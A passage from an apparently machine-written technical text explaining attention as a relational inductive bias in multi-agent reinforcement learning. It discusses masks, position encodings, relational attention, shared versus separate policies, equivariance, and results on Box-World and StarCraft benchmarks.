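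With this mapping, we can answer the three questions from the previous section: the rule takes two entities as its arguments, the layer reuses it for every pair, and any two entities can interact unless the designer removes the link between them. Battaglia and colleagues interpret multiple heads as multiple types of edge between the same two nodes, each with its own rule. In a driving policy, one head might learn to weight vehicles by distance and another by speed, though the architecture doesn't guarantee such a clear division.

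Weighting by distance may look impossible, since the key knows nothing about the receiver. But suppose that the attributes include a vehicle's position $p$ and its square. A query of $(2p_i, -1)$ and a key of $(p_j, p_j^2)$ have the dot product

$$2p_i p_j - p_j^2 = p_i^2 - (p_i - p_j)^2.$$

The term $p_i^2$ is the same for every sender, so it cancels in the softmax. The resulting weight decreases as the squared distance between the two vehicles grows. A product of two separately computed descriptions can therefore measure a relation between the vehicles.

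### A mask is a graph

Designers remove links with a *mask*. The layer replaces the score of a forbidden pair with minus infinity before the softmax, and because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the sender gets a weight of exactly zero. If a mask hides C from A, A's output is 12.7, the same as when C was absent. Mijangos and colleagues prove in general that choosing a mask is the same as choosing the edges of the assumed graph, and they use this result to classify the common kinds of attention. The table follows their scheme, but its third column is derived here from the proof above.

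| Kind of attention | Permitted links | Reorderings that leave the results intact | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-attention | Every pair | All | BERT, a language model that reads in both directions |
| Masked (causal) | Each entity to itself and earlier ones | None on a finite list | GPT and other text generators |
| Encoder-decoder | Inputs to outputs | Inputs among themselves, outputs among themselves | Translation |
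| Graph attention | Given separately for each example | All, if the links move with the entities | Molecules, networks, 3D surfaces |

Mijangos and colleagues give "translation" as the symmetry of masked attention, because shifting all positions by the same amount preserves their order. This holds for an infinite line of positions, but in a finite list the shift moves the last element past the end, and wrapping it around to the front reverses its order relative to all the others.

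Some of their other classifications need correcting. They define "strided" attention as a window over a fixed number of previous elements. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), which introduced the term, uses two heads. One covers the previous $l$ positions and the other covers every $l$-th position, with $l$ near the square root of the sequence length. In a sequence of 100 with $l = 10$, information from any earlier position can therefore arrive in two steps, which a ten-element window would not allow.

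Mijangos and colleagues also list the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, as using strided attention. But Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who designed it, write in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that "the self-attention layers are global", meaning that every patch can attend to every other. The same list includes S4, a state space model with no attention layer.

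In a driving policy, the mask can limit each vehicle to the information it receives. Wright and Horowitz define a set of directed links in which vehicle $i$ is linked to $j$ only if $i$ receives information from $j$, and each vehicle's weighted sum includes only the vehicles it is linked to. Masks also prevent the ambiguity that padding caused for the MLP. When training examples with different numbers of vehicles are padded to fit into one block of memory, the mask excludes the empty places from every sum.

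### What the designer fixes and what training finds

The designer decides what counts as an entity, which links to allow, that all pairs will share one rule, and what form that rule takes. Mijangos and colleagues point out that weights which sum to one behave like probabilities, and they count this as an assumption about the relations. Because the total is fixed, each new sender reduces the share of the others. Thirty neighbours moving at 10 metres per second give the same average as three, so a policy that depends on traffic density must get it from some other attribute.

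Training then sets the query, key and value tables. They stay fixed afterwards, but the attention weights between vehicles still change from moment to moment. Suppose C brakes from 30 to 10 metres per second. Its key rises from 0 to 2, A's weight on C rises from 0.09 to 0.42, and A's output drops from 14.2 to 11.6. In the first layer of an MLP, the weight on C's speed would keep its trained value however C was driving.

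This split distinguishes attention from a graph network whose graph is specified by hand. There, the designer must specify in advance who affects whom. With attention, the designer specifies only who *may* affect whom, and the trained weights determine who does.

### Does a fully connected graph exclude anything?

Under Mijangos and colleagues' formal definition, the relational bias of self-attention is a graph that links every entity to every other. Because this graph excludes no links, one could say that self-attention has a weak bias, as a fully connected layer does for the same reason.

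Attention excludes any rule that depends on the slot. An MLP can easily represent "brake if the vehicle in slot three is slow", but a plain attention layer can't. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that transformers can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a bounded region as closely as desired, even with only two heads of size one. So with unlimited depth, the architecture rules out only the functions that treat entities differently by slot.

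Real transformers are far from this limit, however. A single layer captures interactions only through pairwise dot products, so anything more complicated requires stacked layers. One part of the proof uses $\delta^{-d} + 1$ attention layers, where $d$ is the number of attributes and $\delta$ is the spacing of a grid laid over their values. With five attributes and ten grid steps for each, this construction would require 100,001 layers. Real transformers have far fewer, so in practice they favour functions that a few rounds of pairwise comparison can express.

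The objection is stronger when the task has structure beyond interchangeable entities, such as the local structure of images that convolutional networks build in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. They concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias" after pre-training on about 300 million pictures. Their largest model then reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same pictures, and used about a quarter of the computation.

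That conclusion is little help to someone training a driving policy on far less data. But the experiment suggests that attention has a weaker bias than convolution about *which* entities interact. When data are limited, a designer who already knows which entities interact would do well to encode that in the attention mask. Mijangos and colleagues recommend something similar, provided the restrictions match the structure of the data.

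### Position encodings

Word order affects a sentence's meaning, so a translation network needs to represent it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a *position encoding* to each token, a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that differs at each position in the sequence. Yun and colleagues proved that with trainable encodings, transformers are no longer restricted to equivariant functions and can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. Nearly all language models use some form of position encoding, so the symmetry might seem to exist only in theory.

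For language, that is largely right. Positional encodings preserve the weight sharing, since every token still uses the same query, key and value matrices. Joshi describes the encodings as hints about order that the network can use or ignore, but a network that can ignore order has a much weaker bias than one that must ignore it. Some encodings keep part of the symmetry. For example, if the attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, moving a whole passage along by ten places doesn't change the scores within it.

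A list of vehicles doesn't need position encodings of this kind. The order of the simulator's list means nothing, and each vehicle's place on the road is one of its attributes, so it stays with the vehicle when the list is reordered. Wright and Horowitz don't give their policy list numbers, so it keeps its symmetry under reordering. The objection therefore applies to position encodings, which are a common addition to attention, and anyone comparing multi-agent policies should check whether each network includes them.

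### Features or relations?

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) argue in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* that transformers learn relational tasks inefficiently because they have no explicit way to pass on the relations between entities. An attention layer uses the relation between two entities only to weight the value that the sender passes to the receiver. That value describes the sender and would be the same for any receiver. They call this *sensory* information.

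For some relations the difference is harmless. In the previous section's example of a graph network, each message was the sender's speed $u_j$ minus the receiver's speed $u_i$. Attention sends only $u_j$, but because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(u_j - u_i) = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j\Big) - u_i.$$

A transformer adds each entity's original attributes back to the layer's output, so the next step can subtract the entity's own speed from the weighted average speed. For vehicle A, this gives $14.2 - 10 = 4.2$, which equals the weighted average of the speed differences.

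This fails for vehicle B. Its weights are equal and its output is 20, the same as its own speed, so the difference is zero even though one of the other vehicles is 10 metres per second slower and another is 10 faster. If the values included squared speeds, a later step could recover the spread, as in the *Deep Sets* network, but the model would have to learn this in training.

Altabaa and Lafferty's *relational attention* keeps the weights and changes what they multiply:

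$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\big(r(x_i, x_j)\,W_r + s_j W_s\big).$$

Here $r(x_i, x_j)$ is a list of dot products, each comparing a different learned aspect of the two entities. The *symbol* $s_j$ identifies the sender to the receiver without fully describing the sender. It can represent the sender's position, its position relative to the receiver, or a learned category.

Transformers in which some or all heads used relational attention needed fewer examples than ordinary transformers to learn whether a certain relation held among objects in a grid. The advantage was largest on the hardest task, which required comparing one relation with another. On two standard sets of small photographs, combining relational and ordinary heads raised accuracy from 86.4 to 89.7 per cent on one and from 68.8 to 70.5 per cent on the other, with about 15 per cent fewer parameters. The combination also did better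 on mathematics problems and in language modelling. The main drawback was slower speed, because relational attention lacks the heavily optimised code that exists for ordinary attention.

The grid tasks favour the new design because solving them only requires knowing which objects are the same and which differ, and relational attention supplies almost exactly that information. The photograph and text tasks are fairer tests, and the gains on them were consistent but modest. None of these networks had to act alongside other agents, so the size of the benefit for a multi-agent policy is unknown.

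Ordinary attention still meets Battaglia and colleagues' description of a relational inductive bias, which does not require the network to represent relations explicitly. They also describe an intermediate design that adds a vector for the edge to the sender's value, so that the message can include information about the pair, such as the distance between them. Wright and Horowitz use a version with learned vectors for different kinds of neighbour.

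### When the agents are language models

Each entity in the driving policy is an agent, but when an agent is a language model that reads messages from other agents, the entities are tokens. Three 200-token messages reach the model as a single sequence of 600 tokens. Attention relates each token to the earlier ones by a shared rule, but nothing in the architecture marks tokens 201 to 400 as one agent's message or makes that agent interchangeable with the other two.

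Removing the position encodings would not be enough to restore the symmetry. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that the causal mask alone allows a network to reconstruct the order of its input. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and so on, so each position can attend to a different number of tokens.

Language models are sensitive to order even where it should not matter. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested them with simple questions about sets, such as whether a word belongs to a short list, and repeated each question with the list in every order. The answer depended on the order for a few per cent of the questions. Egressy and Stühmer report earlier work in which rearranging the options of multiple-choice questions reduced a model's performance from good to worse than random guessing.

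Similar effects appear in groups of agents. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debate in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order had a statistically significant effect on the attitudes the agents expressed. Early in the debate, all three leaned further right if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had opened.

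The architecture is only partly responsible for that result. *When Order Matters* (2026) points out that changing the order of speakers in a debate changes what they write, because each responds to what came before. Even a reader that ignored order entirely would therefore receive different messages. A cleaner test shuffles messages that already exist. *When Order Matters* describes a 2026 experiment of this kind, in which independently written viewpoints influenced the outcome more when they came later in the text.

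Egressy and Stühmer show that a designer can restore the missing entities. They number the tokens of each answer option from the same starting point, so that no option comes first, and they replace the causal mask on the prompt with one that removes all links between tokens of different options. Both changes are necessary. If one person in a list finds Paris great and London awful, and another thinks the reverse, a network with shared numbering alone could not match each adjective to its city. The mask keeps each statement together, and Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering the statements then does not change the answer.

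They tested the method on five language models with between one and eight billion parameters. After some retraining, the modified models matched or beat the originals on four sets of multiple-choice questions when the answer options were in random order, and beat them by a wide margin when the order was chosen to cause mistakes. Running any model on every ordering and taking a vote also removes the effect of order, but a question with five options requires 120 runs.

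Treating each agent's message as one of these units would give a language-model agent something close to the driving policy's relational bias, although Egressy and Stühmer tested answer options, not messages. This would suit independent reports from several agents, but it would be a mistake in a conversation where the second message answers the first, because an agent that cannot tell which came first may mistake an objection for the proposal it answers.

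## The gains and costs of treating agents as interchangeable

An attention layer without position encodings treats its entities as interchangeable. When the entities are agents, this is an assumption about the world they act in. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers*, write it as a condition on both the world and the reward. Let $\bar s$ list the states of all $n$ agents, let $\bar a$ list their actions, and let $\psi$ reorder such a list. The agents are interchangeable if, for every $\psi$,

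$$P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \bar a) = P\big(\psi(\bar s') \mid \psi(\bar s), \psi(\bar a)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad r(\bar s, \bar a) = r\big(\psi(\bar s), \psi(\bar a)\big).$$

The controlled vehicles on the merging road meet this condition if they are all the same model. Two of them can then swap positions, speeds and accelerations without affecting the traffic or the reward. A lorry with weak brakes would violate it, unless the designer includes braking power in each vehicle's attributes.

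Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, at least one optimal policy for the whole team ignores the order of the agents. The proof concerns *joint* policies, in which the agents' random choices may depend on one another. Agents that choose separately cannot always carry out such a policy, so the proof does not guarantee that a designer can build in the symmetry for them without reducing the team's performance.

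### How wide a summing network has to be

Like attention, the *Deep Sets* network $\rho\left(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\right)$ avoids learning each of the $n!$ orderings of its $n$ inputs separately. It can also imitate attention if $\phi$ and $\rho$ are large enough, and Zhang and colleagues worked out how large they must be.

They gave $\phi$ and $\rho$ one hidden layer each, made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The target was the summed output of a self-attention layer for $n$ agents with $d$ attributes each, all between 0 and 1. To stay within an error of $\xi$ on every input, the summing network needs a width $W$ of at least

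$$W = \Omega\big(e^{cd}\,\xi^{-1/4}\big)$$

for some constant $c > 0$, once $n$ is large enough. The width is exponential in the number of attributes per agent, not in the number of agents.

The proof compares straight lines with a curve. Along a line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and a network of this shape has at most $8W^2$ of them. The output of the attention layer bends. Its softmax takes exponentials of dot products over $d$ attributes, so its second derivative $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with $d$. A straight piece of length $\ell$ must miss such a curve by at least $\kappa \ell^2/16$ somewhere. On a line of length 2, at least one piece has length $2/(8W^2)$ or more, so

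$$\xi \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{16}\left(\frac{1}{4W^2}\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa}{256\,W^4}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad W \ge \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The result has three limitations. Extra layers can multiply the number of straight pieces, so a deeper summing network might need far less width. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the usual division of the attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. With it, the same argument gives a width exponential in $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover the padded MLP of the merge task, even though they describe the summing network as a permutation-invariant MLP.

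### Learning from a fixed record

Their other theorems concern *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed record of $K$ steps and cannot try anything new. The main danger is that it will overrate a policy that the record hardly covers. The algorithm therefore scores each policy pessimistically, by the lowest estimate from any transformer value function that fits the record well enough, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the estimates range from 4 to 9 for one policy and from 5 to 6 for another, it picks the second.

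This version is *model-free*, meaning that the learner estimates values without predicting how the world will change. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

$$\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C}{K}\left(mL^2d^2\log\frac{mdLBK}{V_{max}} + \log\frac{2\,\mathcal{N}_\Pi}{\delta}\right)},$$

plus a term for how badly the transformer fits the true values. Here $V_{max}$ is the largest possible value, $m$ and $L$ are the transformer's width and depth, and $B$ limits the size of its weights. $C$ measures how poorly the record covers what the best policy would do. $\mathcal{N}_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to represent the whole candidate class closely.

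The number of agents, $n$, does not appear in the formula because the proof measures the transformer's flexibility through its learned weights, and the number of weights does not depend on $n$.

In the *model-based* version, the transformer predicts the agents' next states, and the algorithm picks the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible prediction. The bound for this version grows with the number of agents $n$ as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from 3 to 30 agents raises it by a factor of less than 1.8.

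Team size can still affect the other quantities. Suppose the record comes from 17 agents that each chose at random between two actions. The best joint action then appears about once in $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ steps, and $C$ can be as large as that number. $\mathcal{N}_\Pi$ can also depend on $n$. If all agents share one policy, $\log \mathcal{N}_\Pi$ grows only slowly with $n$, but a class of unrestricted joint policies would be enormous. The theorems show that fitting the *values* need not get much harder as the team grows, but they don't show this for the whole problem.

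Zhang and colleagues assume a shared reward, interchangeable agents, a fully visible state, independent samples that cover the best policy's behaviour, and a transformer able to represent the values or the dynamics closely. Their theorems don't cover an online learner, which has to collect its own data while its teammates' behaviour changes. They also don't establish where attention belongs, because the transformer here serves as a critic or a simulator, while the policy can be any kind of network that respects the symmetry. The bounds are upper limits for one method, and there is no matching proof that a padded MLP must do worse.

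The accompanying experiment has the same restriction. Teams of 3 to 30 agents had to cover as many landmarks as there were agents, and the reward was the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent. Zhang and colleagues varied only the network that estimated values. The transformer achieved higher reward than an MLP or a summing network, and its lead was larger with 30 agents than with 3.

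### Two agents and two tasks

Agents in the landmark task have to spread out, and they can because they start in different places. Without that difference, the symmetry becomes a handicap. Suppose two identical agents receive identical observations and each must choose task 1 or task 2 without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game.

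If the agents share one policy, both choose task 1 with the same probability $\alpha$. Their choices are independent, so the probability of success is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose two agents share a policy, receive identical observations, and must take different tasks. If the policy has no randomness, they always fail because both choose the same task. The best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which succeeds half the time. If the agents carry the labels 1 and 2, the rule "take the task with your number" always succeeds.

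The agents here are interchangeable, whereas with the upside-down 6 and 9 the network assumed a symmetry that the task did not have. An optimal joint policy that ignores the agents' order also exists. It chooses (1, 2) or (2, 1) with probability one half each, which requires one agent's choice to depend on the other's. The loss comes from combining symmetry with independent choices, and no amount of data or network width can remove it.

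How much is lost by treating agents as interchangeable depends on the payoffs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If each taxi chooses a group by tossing a coin, the team earns 1.5 on average. This is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither taxi can raise that average by changing its own choice while the other keeps tossing a coin.

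Emmons and colleagues prove that every local optimum among shared strategies is an equilibrium of this kind. They also prove that, in a broad class of games, if the agents randomise at such an optimum, small changes that differ between agents can improve it. If a trained shared policy still randomises, the agents may therefore need a way to tell themselves apart.

The loss is negligible in other games. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action *a*, and slightly more, $1+\epsilon$, if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Identical robots attempting the second plan would succeed at most 39 per cent of the time, so they do better to choose *a* and lose only $\epsilon$.

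### Larger teams

The loss can grow quickly with the team. Let $n$ be even, and suppose that the team earns 1 only if agents 1 to $n/2$ all choose one task and the remaining agents all choose the other. A shared policy that picks the first task with probability $\theta$ succeeds with probability

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\,\big[\theta(1-\theta)\big]^{n/2} \le 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

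The factor 2 counts the two ways of assigning tasks to halves, and $\theta(1-\theta)$ is never more than $1/4$.

The game appears in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) prove the same result, $2/2^n$ of the optimal reward. They study teams whose members may have different policies, observations or actions, and use the game as part of their case against sharing one policy.

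With more than two agents, however, this example does not fairly test interchangeability, because reordering the agents can change the outcome. With four agents, the choices (1, 1, 2, 2) earn the reward but (1, 2, 1, 2) do not. If any equal split earned the reward, the best shared policy would succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which falls only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Other tasks with fully interchangeable agents are at least as hard as the fixed halves. In a game that Fu and colleagues use, $n$ agents must choose $n$ different tasks. The best shared policy picks tasks uniformly at random and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$.

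| Agents | Two fixed halves | Any equal split | All tasks different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 0.04% |

Labelled agents can succeed every time in all three games.

Whether a real task resembles these games depends partly on its reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose there are four tasks, the score of each is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest of the four scores. Agents that all behave alike can earn at most 0.25, by putting a quarter of their effort into each task, while four specialists, one per task, earn 1. But specialising gains nothing if a task's score is the smallest effort any agent puts into it, so that everybody has to take part,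 or if the reward is the sum of all efforts.

The games above also depend on the agents having identical observations. Amir and colleagues found that agents sharing one network learned to behave differently once they could sense one another, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Two vehicles on a road are never in the same place, so a shared driving policy can usually assign them different roles by position. Sharing a network is riskiest when the observations leave out whatever distinguishes the agents.

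### Ways to tell agents apart

The simplest remedy is to add a label to each agent's observation. Fu and colleagues tested labels in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and one has to step aside. A shared policy scored −0.64 without labels and −0.48, the optimum, with them. Labels also helped on nine of ten maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. On the map where five soldiers face six, they raised the win rate from 35 to 89 per cent.

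An attention layer remains equivariant when a label is one of each agent's attributes, just as it does when a vehicle's position is one. However, the designer gives up automatic transfer between agents. What the network learns about agent 3 is no longer guaranteed to apply to agent 4, and a network trained with labels 1 to 17 was not trained on label 18.

Labels can also be difficult to learn from. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested 16 agents with 16 possible actions in a repeated game. An agent earned 1 for an action that nobody else chose, and $1/k$ if $k$ agents chose the same one. Separate policies averaged 0.64, compared with 0.13 for a shared policy with labels and 0.06 for a shared policy without them. When the goal was for all agents to choose the *same* action, the order reversed. The shared policy averaged 1.00 without labels and 0.55 with them, and separate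 policies averaged 0.07.

The team earns 0.06 when everyone picks the same action. Independent, uniformly random choices would earn $1 - (15/16)^{16} \approx 0.64$, as much as the separate policies did, and a shared policy without labels can represent such choices. Sharing a policy therefore does not force the score to be this low.

Tessera and colleagues attribute the labelled policy's problems to training updates that push the shared weights in opposite directions when agents see the same thing but need to act differently. A policy given only the label, without the observation, did better. They instead use a second network to generate a full set of policy weights from each label. This method performed as well as separate policies in a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, though it can require many extra parameters.

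A milder option is to label kinds of entity instead of individuals. Chen and Zhang (2024), in *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, label each entity as an agent or a landmark, and a driving policy could similarly label vehicles as lorries or cars. Members of a kind remain interchangeable, so experience still transfers among them and new members can join. However, these labels don't help distinguish two identical cars in identical situations.

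Giving each agent a separate policy removes the tie completely, but the agents then share no experience. In the StarCraft tests by Fu and colleagues, separate policies did worse than an unlabelled shared policy on seven of ten maps. On one of those maps, they won 13 per cent of battles, while the shared policy won 92 per cent. Separate policies did better in simulated football, where they beat the labelled policy in three of six drills.

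Training separate policies can also produce conflicting updates. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents earn 2 if their actions differ, 0 if both choose action 0, and −1 if both choose action 1. Suppose each currently chooses action 0 with probability 0.7. Each agent then expects $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ from action 0 and $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 = 1.1$ from action 1. Both therefore switch to action 1, and the team earns −1, the worst possible result.

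Zhong and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one after another, so that the second adapts to the first agent's new policy. They also tried their algorithm with one shared policy on a simulated walking robot whose body parts were the agents. Sharing the policy made the algorithm settle on worse behaviour, and the loss was greater when the agents' roles were more varied. The body parts have different jobs, so this is evidence of the harm in treating agents as interchangeable when they are not.

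Finally, the agents can *act* one after another within each step, each seeing the earlier choices. In the two-task game, the first agent picks either task and the second takes the other. Fu and colleagues used self-attention to read the earlier actions, so that a single network could handle any number of them. In a game with four agents and four tasks, it learned all 24 correct assignments, while separate policies settled on one. However, the agents must communicate during execution, and training converges more slowly, especially in large teams. The agents also need an order of play, which gives each one a temporary label.

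### Rotations, reflections and compass directions

Agents in physical space often have another kind of symmetry. Rotating the whole landmark task by 30 degrees rotates the correct movements by 30 degrees too. Chen and Zhang built actors and critics that have this property for every shift, rotation and reflection in three dimensions, which together are known as E(3). For a rotation or reflection $R$, the actor satisfies $f(Rx) = R f(x)$, while the critic's estimate stays the same. Both are graph networks whose messages preserve these symmetries.

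In the landmark task and two similar ones, making only the critic equivariant was enough to beat the plain MLPs and an ordinary graph-network critic. Making the actor equivariant as well improved performance further in four of the tested versions. Without further training, actors trained in teams of three performed almost as well in teams of six as MLPs trained with six agents for 750,000 steps.

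Chen and Zhang justify the design with a theorem that a symmetric game has an optimal policy that respects the symmetry, even when agents act separately, provided each observation reveals the full state. They overlook ties. If two robots meet head-on in the exact middle of an empty corridor, the scene is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy must step left or right with equal probability. It cannot use the rule "keep right", because the mirror image of that rule is "keep left". The robots therefore block each other half the time, as in the two-task game. Exact ties are rare when positions are continuous, so the practical effect is probably small.

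Often the larger problem is that the environment is less symmetric than the network. On StarCraft, Chen and Zhang found that an equivariant critic helped on one map and not on another. Units there can move only north, south, east or west, so only quarter turns preserve the symmetry. If a situation that calls for a move north is rotated by 45 degrees, the right response is a move north-east, which isn't available. For this reason, Chen and Zhang left the StarCraft actor as a plain MLP, so the result does not test an equivariant policy. The computer-controlled enemies may also behave differently in rotated situations.

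*Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) bounds how much a team loses when its policy enforces a symmetry that the road layout has only approximately. Relaxing the constraint can reduce this loss. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an equivariant network with an unconstrained one. The method in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) learns where the symmetry fails by training two predictors of what happens next, one with the symmetry built in and one without. It switches to an unconstrained policy where their predictions differ most.

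## Attention compared with other network architectures

Attention and summing networks both treat their input as a set, ignoring the order of its entities. If this symmetry alone helps agents learn, either should work, and a summing network takes less compute. An influential early test of attention in a policy compared it with convolution but did not include a summing network.

### Box-World

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduces a puzzle called Box-World. A 12-by-12-pixel room contains coloured keys and locked boxes. Each key works once, on a lock of its own colour. Most boxes hold another key, and one holds a gem. Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and opening a wrong box ends the level. The reward is 10 for the gem, 1 for each correct box and −1 for a wrong one.

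Zambaldi and colleagues' network processes the image with two convolutional layers and treats each cell of the resulting grid, with its coordinates attached, as an entity. It receives no labels identifying keys. One or more attention blocks then relate every cell to every other. The network takes the maximum of each feature over all cells, and a small MLP turns the result into a policy and a value estimate. For comparison, the researchers trained a control network with three to six blocks of convolutions in place of the attention blocks.

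During training, the correct sequence had between one and four boxes. The table gives the share of levels each network solved.

| Test levels | With attention | With convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| Sequence of 6 boxes | Over 88% | 5% |
| Sequence of 8 or 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock never needed together in training | 97% | 13% |

In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. One attention block was enough when wrong turns led to a single extra box, but the network needed more blocks when they led to three, as one would expect if each block adds a round of comparisons.

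In Box-World, a key and its lock can be at opposite ends of the room. Attention compares them directly, using the same rule at any distance. The control networks use 3-by-3 convolutions, which pass information such as a lock's colour along one cell at a time. Each control block contains two convolutions, so three blocks reach 6 cells and six blocks reach 12. The Box-World results therefore show the value of comparing distant entities directly, but they can't show whether attention does this better than a graph network or a summing network would.

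In the same paper, Zambaldi and colleagues tested both designs on seven StarCraft II mini-games, where the difference was much smaller. In a fight with two kinds of enemy, the attention network scored 736 and the control network 602. In five other games the two scores were equal or within 5 per cent. The control network collected more minerals and gas (5,055 against 4,906), although Zambaldi and colleagues write that attention did at least as well in every game. Both networks far outscored earlier ones on several games, which the researchers attribute partly to a better learning algorithm and longer training.

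Networks trained to collect minerals with two soldiers were also tested with five. The best attention network performed better than the control, but results varied widely between training runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

In all these games, a single network chooses the actions. The two soldiers are not really separate agents, since neither has to predict what the other will do.

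### StarCraft battles and plain networks

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is within that unit's range. Two methods without a relational layer set the standard on this benchmark.

The first, MAPPO, is an actor-critic method that adds a centralised critic to independent PPO. Like any form of PPO, it limits how far one update can change the action probabilities.

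The second, QMIX, has no separate actor. Each agent $i$ has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of each of its actions, and it picks the action with the highest value. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' values into one estimate for the team:

$$Q_{team} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{team}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

Because a rise in $Q_i$ can never lower the team's value, the actions that maximize each agent's $Q_i$ together maximize $f$. VDN, a simpler method, adds the agents' values. Neither method needs to combine the values when the agents act.

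MAPPO and QMIX usually use fully connected layers for input and output, often with a recurrent layer between them for memory. Every ally and enemy has its own input slot, as in the padded MLP for the merge task. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both algorithms on five SMAC battles and one from its successor, SMACv2. The table shows their win rates alongside a finding from *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which trained agents that could see only the time and their own identity number.

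| Battle | Can agents win without seeing anything? | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8 (3s5z) | Yes, as often as agents that can see | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| 10 against 12 (MMM2) | Sometimes | 74.2% | 81.4% |
| 5 against 6 (5m_vs_6m) | No | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| 6 against 8 (6h_vs_8z) | No | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| 6 against 24 (corridor) | No | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| 5 against 5, random units (SMACv2) | No | 36.8% | 47.5% |

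Agents that see nothing can win the original SMAC battles because the same units always start in the same places and the enemy follows fixed rules. The team can memorise a sequence of moves and replay it. Ellis and colleagues found only four SMAC maps where no such policy learned to play well. When they predicted QMIX's team value from the time step alone, the typical error on most maps was about a tenth of the value or less.

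This makes simple networks look better than they are, for two reasons. A policy that doesn't need information about other units gains nothing from a layer that relates them. And if each slot always holds the same kind of soldier in roughly the same place, using separate weights for each slot does little harm.

SMACv2 draws each team's unit types at random and varies the starting positions, so that the two sides mirror each other in some battles and the enemy surrounds the team in others. It also replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with the game's real ones. Agents that could see nothing failed on every map. MAPPO and QMIX won roughly half of the evenly matched battles and very few of those with 20 units against 23.

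The plain networks still learned a good deal about fighting with unfamiliar teams, so coordination does not require a relational layer. Their scores also depend heavily on the implementation. Yu and colleagues found MAPPO about 11 points ahead of QMIX on the SMACv2 battle, but Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX usually matched or beat MAPPO and learned from less experience. A gain of ten points from a new architecture is therefore convincing only if both networks use the same code and tuning.

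### Networks that write their own weights

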